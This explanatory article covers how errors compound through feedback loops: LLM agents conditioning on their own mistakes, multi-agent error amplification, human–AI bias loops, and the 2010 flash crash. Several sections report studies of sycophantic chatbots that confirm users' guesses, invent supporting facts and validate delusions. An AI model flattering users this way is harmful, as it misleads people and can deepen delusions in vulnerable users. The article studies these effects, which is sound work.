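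Wider data can help even when the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for such systems, no method can always avoid exponential growth in error using only the expert's ordinary recordings. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, which pushes the system slightly off course so that the recordings show how the expert recovers. In the example, a single recording in which e wasn't zero would show whether the expert subtracts 1.2 · e, as on machine A, or adds it, as on machine B. On a simulated running robot, training on recordings with enough noise worked about as well as more complex methods that need further demonstrations from the expert.

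### Language models that read their own mistakes

Language models choose from a fixed set of tokens, so the exponential result for continuous actions doesn't apply to them directly. Simchowitz and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that, with a suitable training objective, imitation of text need not get worse as runs get longer. But a language-model agent reads its own earlier output, including its mistakes, and this can make further mistakes more likely.

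Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. The prompt contained a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so accuracy on individual turns was falling as the run went on.

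To test whether long prompts alone caused this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. They call the second effect self-conditioning. It is positive feedback, and it plausibly arises because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far.

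When larger models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model) answered directly, they were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but they also became less accurate as it filled with errors. When Qwen3 models could reason at length before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and training for correct results may also have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern.

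Other remedies worked less reliably. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but it suits only tasks in which the older turns don't matter. Asking the Gemma3 models to recheck their total at every turn helped early on, but it then filled up their prompts and made accuracy collapse sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking, partly because they made arithmetic errors while doing it.

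Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from more realistic tests. They judged that agents had repeated or built on their own mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step of a realistic task was wrong.

The evidence on newer models is less direct. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) still describes self-conditioning as something that reasoning removes, but it studies the same small Qwen3 models. It also suggests that an explicit written counter is a simple way to damp errors. In an earlier test by Pai and Xian with 196 dependent tool calls, models lost track of the round number, which was only implicit. The newer paper's experiments used a written counter, and the count stayed correct.

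Current frontier models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models that write code to simulate three-dimensional scenes. On one set of tasks, Fable 5.1 running inside Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra each scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra declined much less inside OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, so the size of the decline also depends on the software around the model. The benchmark doesn't vary the errors in a model's history. The decline could therefore come from self-conditioning, ordinary accumulation of errors, or the difficulty of fitting more stages together.

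### When several agents share the work

When one agent hands its work to another, the second agent can pass on an error, enlarge it or remove it. The amplification factor for a chain of agents is the error at the end divided by the error at the start, so a value below one means the chain reduces the error.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit on how often a team fails when it divides up a task. If n agents each do one part, their errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent fails at its part. The table compares dividing a task among three agents, each with a 10% chance of error, with having each agent do the whole task.

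| Arrangement | Chance that the result is wrong | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent does a third of the task, with no checks | 27.1% | 2.71 |
| The same, with a checker that catches and fixes 70% of errors | 8.7% | 0.87 |
| Each agent does the whole task and the majority wins, with independent errors | 2.8% | 0.28 |
| The same, but all three always make the same errors | 10% | 1 |

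A single agent that did all three parts, with the same error rate on each, would also fail 27.1% of the time, so the factor of 2.71 doesn't mean that dividing the task caused the failures. The checker and the vote reduce errors because they compare one piece of work with something else. The last row shows that a vote doesn't help if all the voters are wrong on the same cases.

### A chain that reduced unsupported claims

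Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, measured how errors changed along chains of two or three language models. The first model answered a question on one of ten topics, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each later model received the question and all previous answers, and wrote a new answer. The researchers split every answer into single claims, then used reference facts and a language-model judge to score each claim from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning content without factual support.

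In 250 chains of three models, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.644. In 250 chains of two models, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.837.

Some of this improvement came from the choice of models. The published averages match exactly if GPT-5.3 always went first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 therefore also reflects differences between GPT-5.3 and LLaMA-3-70B. An experiment with all six orders helps separate these differences from the effect of seeing earlier answers. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with GPT-5.3's average of 0.418 when it went first. For this model, seeing two earlier answers seems to have reduced the score by about a fifth. The final scores were lowest, at 0.263 and 0.271, when LLaMA-3-70B went last.

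The chains also lost correct information. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the chains of three. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one model to the next and classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 11% as deleted and 4% as "overcorrected", which includes true claims that a later model distorted or removed. Another 21% were hallucinations that remained, and 7% were hallucinations that got worse. An answer with fewer claims can have fewer unsupported ones without being more useful.

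### Teams that worked without comparing notes

Kim, Gu and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. Their December 2025 paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, reports that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and that a coordinating agent limited the amplification to 4.4 times. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* quotes both figures as error-amplification factors.

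Kim and colleagues call the figures 17.2 and 4.4 "trace-level" factors, which are estimates, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that the teams failed 17.2 or 4.4 times as often as a single agent. A single agent already failed 53.4% of the tasks, so no team could fail more than 1.87 times as often. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. They put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but the average success rates in their paper imply slightly lower values, which the last column shows.

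| Design | Trace-level factor | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1 |
| Independent agents, whose answers are simply joined together | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| A coordinator that directs and checks the others | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| A coordinator plus some debate | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

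The averages cover 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The independent teams did worst because they had no step that compared the answers, not even a final vote. This explains much of the contrast with the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues tested, where every later model could read and rewrite the earlier answers. In the teams with debate or a coordinator, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7%, and by 31.4% on financial analysis, where numbers are relatively easy to check. Factual errors rose by 4.6% in the independent teams.

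Fewer factual errors didn't lead to more completed tasks on average, because checking uses up effort. Kim and colleagues gave every design the same total computing budget. A team with a coordinator averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so each turn had to be shorter.

The results also depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divided naturally into regulatory filings, news and company operations, a coordinator and its team completed 63.1% of tasks, against 34.9% for a single agent. On a planning test in the game Minecraft, a single agent completed 56.8%, a coordinator and its team 28.2%, and the independent teams 17.0%. In the coordinated team, one agent looked up a recipe and another checked the inventory, although a single agent could have done both almost instantly.

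The most robust finding was that, across all the benchmarks, teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the rule also holds for the stronger models of late 2026, fewer tasks will gain from a team, because a single agent will pass that threshold on more of them.

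### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

A designer can't predict from these averages how errors will move through a particular team. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method for predicting this from measurements of individual agents.

The researchers run a team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error added to an input. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, with separate scores for factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. From about 100 such comparisons, REPA estimates how changes in the messages each agent receives alter its input as a whole, and how a change in that input alters its output. It then multiplies these responses along each route through the team and adds the results across routes.

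Suppose an error passes through three agents that multiply it by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. If they work in sequence, the final answer changes by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 times the original error. If the third agent also reads the first agent's answer directly and weights both answers equally, the factor rises to 0.54, because half of its input bypasses the second agent, which damps errors most. When agents send work back and forth for a fixed number of rounds, REPA treats each round as another link in the chain, so it doesn't need to assume that the loop is stable.

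On questions that REPA hadn't been fitted to, its predictions of which conditions would spread errors most had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measurements. A regression from the original error to the final one, which ignored the steps in between, reached 0.47. These are averages over three Qwen models and six team designs. Across ten subject areas, REPA's rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The size of the changes was harder to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, REPA's average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26.

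REPA predicts how much an answer will change, not whether it will be wrong. Its predictions also depend on the language model that scores the changes. That model's scores agreed well with those of two stronger models on factual errors (concordance 0.87) but less well on hallucination (0.60). Yu and colleagues note that this check doesn't validate the scores behind the main predictions, because those came from an earlier procedure.

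In their experiments, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when a factual error reached all the agents through their common input. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when the error reached only one agent. An agent with different information can correct another agent's mistake, but agents that all start from the same mistake have less to compare it with. Adding a checker to a team may therefore help little if the checker reads the same faulty document as everyone else.

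The same measurements can show where a repair would do most good. In one test, the researchers disabled some agents' functions, which reduced a team's accuracy from 32% to about 17%. Restoring the instructions of only the agent that REPA picked out brought accuracy back to about 31%. In a second test, giving retrieved documents to one agent that REPA selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens.

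### Two agents that kept replying

The chains described so far end with a final answer. When two agents answer each other, the chain becomes a closed loop and may have no natural end. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of language-model agents, describes two agents that exchanged messages for nine days.

A long exchange doesn't by itself show that an error is growing. If every message produces exactly one reply, the number of messages per round stays constant, so the loop gain is 1. The total cost still rises because each message adds to it. If each message instead has a 10% chance of being the last, the exchange averages ten messages.

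In larger groups, the number of messages can grow with each round. If four agents share a channel and each replies to every message from the others, one message leads to three replies, then nine, then 27, reaching 59,049 in the tenth round. A minimum waiting time between replies would slow this growth but wouldn't end it. A cap on messages or spending would end it, though possibly in the middle of useful work. A rule that agents reply only when they have new information or an unanswered question would lower the gain itself, if the agents could judge this correctly.

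## Loops through human beliefs and judgements

When an AI system learns from people and people learn from the system, errors can pass from people's judgements into the system and from its output back into people's judgements. Researchers have measured both steps in experiments and have looked for signs of the full loop in records of long chatbot conversations.

### A small bias in judging faces

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first asked 50 people to each judge 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and participants said whether its faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants gave that answer 53.08% of the time, a bias of 3.08 percentage points.

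The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again evenly balanced. It classified 65.33% of them as more sad. A new group of 50 people then judged 300 arrays in six blocks. After each judgement, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. This group had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, and did so 61.44% of the time in the last block. The 61.44% counts only their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that array, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying it.

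| Stage | Bias going in (points) | Bias coming out (points) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group to network | 3.08 | 15.33 | 5.0 |
| Network to second group, average of six blocks | 15.33 | 6.3 | 0.41 |
| Network to second group, last block | 15.33 | 11.44 | 0.75 |
| Whole chain, last block | 3.08 | 11.44 | 3.7 |

All the amplification happened in the network, and the people who worked with it took on at most three-quarters of its bias. The gain of 5.0 is imprecise because it comes from dividing by a small number. The 95% confidence interval for the first group's answers runs from 51% to 56%, so the gain could be from about 2.6 to 15 even if the network's figure were exact. The second group's bias was rising from block to block, and the experiment ended before showing where it would settle.

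Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers, so the error went through the loop only once. A second pass couldn't have had the same gain, because multiplying 11.44 points by 5.0 gives 57, and the largest possible bias is 50, at which the network would call every array more sad. People also corrected themselves with practice. The first group's bias fell from 6.72 points in its first block to an average of 1.87 in the later ones, so a network trained only on the later answers would have started from a smaller error.

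### Why noisy answers made the network worse

To find out where the amplification came from, the researchers trained the same network on other sets of labels.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels (points) | Network's bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
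| Random answers, 53% of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

With random labels, the faces give no clue to the answer, so the network does best by always answering "more sad", which matches the labels 53% of the time. The earlier model that labels every health worker a nurse shows the same effect. With nearly correct labels, the faces determine almost every answer, and a slight bias towards "more sad" changes little. Participants' labels fall between these two cases, so the bias can determine the network's answer on arrays that people found hard.

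The biased network was still slightly more accurate than the people it learned from (66% against 63%), so deferring to it was not unreasonable.

A chain made up only of people didn't amplify the bias. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays, calling 54.8% of them more sad, not significantly different from the first group's 53.08%. Another 50 people saw those answers while making their own judgements, and their bias didn't detectably change. They switched their answer in 11% of disagreements with another person, compared with 33% for participants who disagreed with the network.

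Part of that difference came from the label "AI". The share of "more sad" judgements in the last block reached only 55.28% when the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, and 54.6% when they presented people's answers as an AI's. The effect was largest when the answers had the network's stronger bias and participants believed they were working with an AI.

### What accurate AI did to judgement

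The same feedback can also correct people's judgements. In Glickman and Sharot's second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and worked with three simple algorithms in turn. As before, they gave their own estimate first. One algorithm, which was always right, reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Another 50 people worked only with the accurate algorithm for five blocks. Their error fell by 3.6 points on average, and they improved as they went on.

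An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised participants' bias by 2.0 points, a gain of 0.08. Bias rose by 5.0 points, a gain of 0.20, among people who worked only with this algorithm. The third algorithm's errors were just as large on average but random in direction, and it produced no detectable bias.

Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. A company that asked users whether a system had swayed them would therefore tend to miss the harmful cases.

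The third experiment used the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. After people looked at these images, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4%. The share didn't rise in a group that saw abstract patterns instead. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long such effects last. This matters for the loop because a bias that fades within an hour is unlikely to reach the next round of training data.

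### True examples that fit the user's guess

A chatbot can also mislead people with examples that are all true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, and everyone first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

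| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To conflict with the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12 in the first condition and 2-8-14 in the third. Both sequences obey the rule, but only 2-8-14 shows that the guess is too narrow. The chatbot without special instructions had about the same effect as the one told to confirm guesses. The large drops in confidence were mostly appropriate, because most guesses were wrong.

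The difference in discovery between confirming and conflicting sequences was too small to be reliable. The contrast with random sequences was much clearer, although 16% of the people who got random sequences left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who got confirming ones. The puzzle was also abstract and little was at stake, so people may respond differently when a chatbot confirms their political or medical beliefs.

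Batista and Griffiths explain the result mathematically. Suppose a user thinks theory A is 60% likely and theory B 40% likely, and names one of them with those probabilities. The chatbot replies with the kind of example she would expect if that theory were true. If she treats the example as independent evidence and repeats the process, her expected belief in A stays at exactly 60%, because the examples contain no information about the world. But each user becomes surer of one theory or the other. In the long run, about 60 of 100 such users would be certain of A and 40 of B, whichever theory was true.

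### How a rational user can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, examine whether careful reasoning would protect a user. In their model, a user and a chatbot discuss a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the user starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to her belief in it.
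2. The chatbot draws two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

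Each report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The first report therefore raises the user's confidence in that answer from 50% to 60%, and she passes 99% once she has heard twelve more reports for one answer than for the other. The researchers count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

The model's numbers imply that less than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot spiral. In the simulations, the rate rose with π, the probability that the chatbot responds sycophantically, and reached 50% when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that π is between 50% and 70% for a range of leading models. A chatbot that invented facts at random also caused spirals, but fewer than a sycophantic one, because its errors didn't depend on what the user had said.

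The first remedy tested was a chatbot that can select facts but never invent them, which reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. Suppose this chatbot has two true facts to choose from and reports one that supports the user's stated answer whenever it can. If she states the false answer, at least one of the facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for an impartial report. Early on, most reports still favor the true answer. But once her belief in the true answer drops below 29%, she states the false one so often that most of the facts she hears support it. If she starts at 50%, her belief falls below 29% once she has heard three more facts supporting the false answer than the true one.

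The second remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that she estimated π as well as the answer. Spirals became much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they still occurred more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values, she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. Combining the two remedies didn't remove the effect. A truthful chatbot misled the informed user more often than one that could make things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

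The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the title needs some qualification, because the user in the basic model reasons correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot. The informed user correctly understands how the chatbot works, so probability theory limits how often she can go wrong. If she starts undecided, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues respond that small increases matter, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

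Real users may do worse than the informed user in the model. In two widely reported cases, people came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiraling. On the other hand, the user in the model learns only from the chatbot, whereas most people can also ask a friend or a doctor.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, include outside evidence in a related model and find that it can reverse a false conviction if it is strong enough. Their model also contains an explicit threshold. Let H be the log-odds of the false belief, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it is wrong. Without outside evidence, and if the user has no prior leaning,

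dH/dt = a·H − 2r·sinh(H)

Here a is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how strongly the user responds to flattery, and r is how readily the user returns to doubt. For small H, sinh(H) is almost equal to H, so a slight leaning fades if a is below 2r and grows if a is above it. The sinh term then stops the growth. With r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the user ends up about 84% confident in whichever answer they first leaned towards. Ghosh and colleagues didn't estimate a or r from data on real users.

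### Chatbots and shared delusions

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The person voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the person returns more convinced. Each message also stays in the conversation, which the chatbot reads before its next reply.

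A test of the idea used 300 simulated conversations, each of which began with a user saying that the rest of the team hadn't invited them to lunch. Paranoia in the user's messages predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message (a coefficient of 0.45), and the chatbot's paranoia predicted the user's (0.37). But GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot, so the simulation is better evidence of how a chatbot responds to a user than of how a person responds to a chatbot.

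Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for influence in both directions between user and chatbot in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. In the researchers' statistical model, each flagged message makes later ones more likely, and this effect then fades.

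The table gives the strength of each influence in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by 2.7. The half-lives are in messages from the party being influenced.

| Path | Initial strength | Half-life (messages) | Left after five messages | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
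| Person to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.32 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the person has a very strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect shrinks by 78% with each chatbot message. The chatbot's influence on itself starts much weaker, but it lasts longer and builds up because the chatbot produces delusional messages more often. On average, this influence tripled the odds of another delusional message, and for about a quarter of chatbot messages it multiplied the odds by more than seven.

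This resembles the self-conditioning described earlier, in which language models made more mistakes after reading their own mistakes. A person's moment of doubt may therefore not be enough to change how a chatbot responds. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad message as well as whether they avoid producing one.

Starting a new conversation removes the old messages from the chatbot's input, but users can bring the old state back. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, describe a user who had a chatbot write a text to preserve its personality, then pasted that text into several new conversations. In the same logs, they found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages.

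### Whether the delusions would have happened anyway

A rival view is that chatbots only supply the content of delusions that people would have had anyway. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long incorporated books, films, music and new technology into their delusions, though they accept that sycophantic chatbots may reinforce psychotic thinking. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, argue that chatbots differ from earlier technologies because they may help construct a delusion through endless personalized replies. In control terms, a television broadcast is an open loop because it continues unchanged whatever the viewer believes, whereas a chatbot's next message depends on what the person has just written.

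Mehta and colleagues tested the rival view by removing the path from chatbot to person from their statistical model. The reduced model fitted the logs significantly worse, so the chatbot's messages helped predict the person's later messages even after the model accounted for the person's own earlier ones. This doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced the person, because a sleepless night or a return to a favourite topic could have made both parties' messages more delusional.

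The labels are uncertain too. Human raters agreed only moderately on which messages were delusional (a kappa of 0.53 for users' messages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). About a third of the user messages that the language model flagged were not delusional according to most of the raters. The model also read the three preceding messages before labelling each one. If seeing a delusional chatbot message made the model more likely to flag the user's reply, the measured influence would be too high.

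The sample is also biased because most participants came through journalists or a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Conversations in which a strange idea came up and then faded are therefore missing, so the logs can't show how often the loop damps errors. Mehta and colleagues also didn't measure the effect of messages in which a chatbot disagreed with the user.

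Medical records provide a less selective sample. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre and found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 and set off new symptoms in only three who were previously healthy. This fits the view that most of those affected were already vulnerable, but it doesn't imply that they would have become equally ill without a chatbot.

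For 17 of the 28 patients, or 61%, this was a first psychotic episode. Among patients with psychosis whose notes recorded harmless chatbot use, the share was 18%. Early illness may make people more susceptible to a chatbot's influence, or people who are becoming ill may turn to chatbots more. The records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and they include only cases where a clinician noted the chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, likewise concludes that existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

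A trial that deliberately fed people's delusions would be unethical, but changes in chatbots provide a partial test. Of Bergson and colleagues' 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o, which OpenAI later made more sycophantic by training on users' ratings. Chatbot use was also growing, so the count alone is weak evidence. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 pushed back more and escalated less than GPT-4o in a benchmark of simulated 20-turn conversations. As models that push back replace those that don't, new cases per user should become rarer if chatbots contribute to these illnesses, and stay about as common if chatbots only affect the content of the delusions.

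## Loops through markets

A market price can join many separate trading systems into one loop. When one fund's program sells shares, the price falls, which changes the input to every other program that reads the price, even if the funds' owners have never heard of one another.

### How selling leads to more selling

Many funds control their risk by targeting a level of volatility, which measures how much prices move. When volatility rises, they hold fewer shares. Suppose a fund is at its target with $60 million in shares that move by about 1% a day. If measured volatility rises to 1.25%, the fund has to sell a fifth of its shares, or $12 million, to return to its target. The sale lowers the price, which adds to measured volatility, so this fund and others with similar rules may have to sell again.

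Rules that respond to losses have the same effect. Portfolio insurance, popular in the 1980s, sells shares as their prices fall so that a portfolio's value stays above a chosen floor. Such formulas covered $60–90 billion of shares when stock markets crashed in October 1987, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026).

Prices also provide negative feedback, because a lower price attracts bargain hunters. Suppose that after a 1% fall, automatic rules trigger enough selling to lower the price by another 0.7%, while bargain hunters buy enough to raise it by 0.4%. The loop gain is 0.3, and the total fall is 1/(1−0.3), or about 1.4%. If the bargain hunters stop buying, the gain rises to 0.7 and the total fall to 3.3%, even though the selling rules haven't changed.

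Long calm periods may make such loops more dangerous. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) models AI traders whose preferred holding, before trading costs, is inversely proportional to the square of volatility. A rise in volatility from 1% to 1.25% would cut that holding by 36%. These traders therefore build up large positions while prices are steady, and Qiu and Han hypothesize that a shock then makes many of them sell together.

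### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

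The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled investors that day. By 2:30 p.m. the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took, and it finished in about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

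High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly but rarely hold much, probably bought many of the first contracts. They soon began selling them, and then trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds shortly before the low point, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

This resale inflated the volume that set the program's pace. Suppose each contract the program sold changed hands k times before it reached a lasting buyer. Each contract sold in one minute would then add k contracts to the volume, and the program would sell 0.09k more contracts in the next minute. If k is 5, the loop has a gain of 0.45 and the effect fades, but if k is 12, the gain is 1.08 and the program sells faster and faster. Like the rules of the two Amazon booksellers, the program's rule had no check to slow it down at an absurd price.

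| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3%, and high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they had built up |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls by another 1.7%, and standing offers to buy shrink to about $58 million |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then begins to rise |
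| 2:51 | The program finishes |

During the pause, no trade could lower the price or add to the volume, so the feedback loop was interrupted. Traders could still place and cancel orders, and more of them became willing to buy.

Other pauses made matters worse because, unlike an exchange-wide pause, they stopped individual buyers while sellers kept trading. At about 2:45, many firms' trading systems stopped automatically because prices had moved past preset limits. Each firm was protecting itself, but together they removed many of the buyers from the market for individual shares. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders of a penny. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

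The SEC responded with a trial of circuit breakers, rules that stop trading after a large price move. These paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. For US index futures, CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists limits at declines of 7%, 13% and 20%. The main indices were down 9 to 10% at their lowest point in the 2010 crash, so a 7% limit would probably have taken effect partway through.

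### Disputes over the cause

CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, rejected the emphasis on the mutual fund. The day after the report, CME Group (2010) pointed out that the fund had accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and that it had sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

The official figures support the second point. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, or about 6,700 a minute, but the market recovered. The program's sales therefore weren't enough to cause a crash when there were willing buyers. Its share of trading volume, less than 5%, was also well below its 9% target, so the volume loop was weaker than the program's settings imply.

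However, other figures suggest that the program mattered. Up to 2:45, long-term investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, and those who were adding to them bought about 50,000. If the program had not sold its 35,000 and everyone else had behaved the same way, these sales and purchases would have roughly balanced.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) compared the crash with the three previous days and found that the high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell. If that is right, the same pattern that was harmless on ordinary days contributed to a crash when a large seller arrived and buyers were scarce.

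In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and the CFTC found that his actions had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the full record of orders to the millisecond and considered it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and such orders had little or no relationship to later price movements. Their data fitted the official explanation that a large sale hit an unsettled market.

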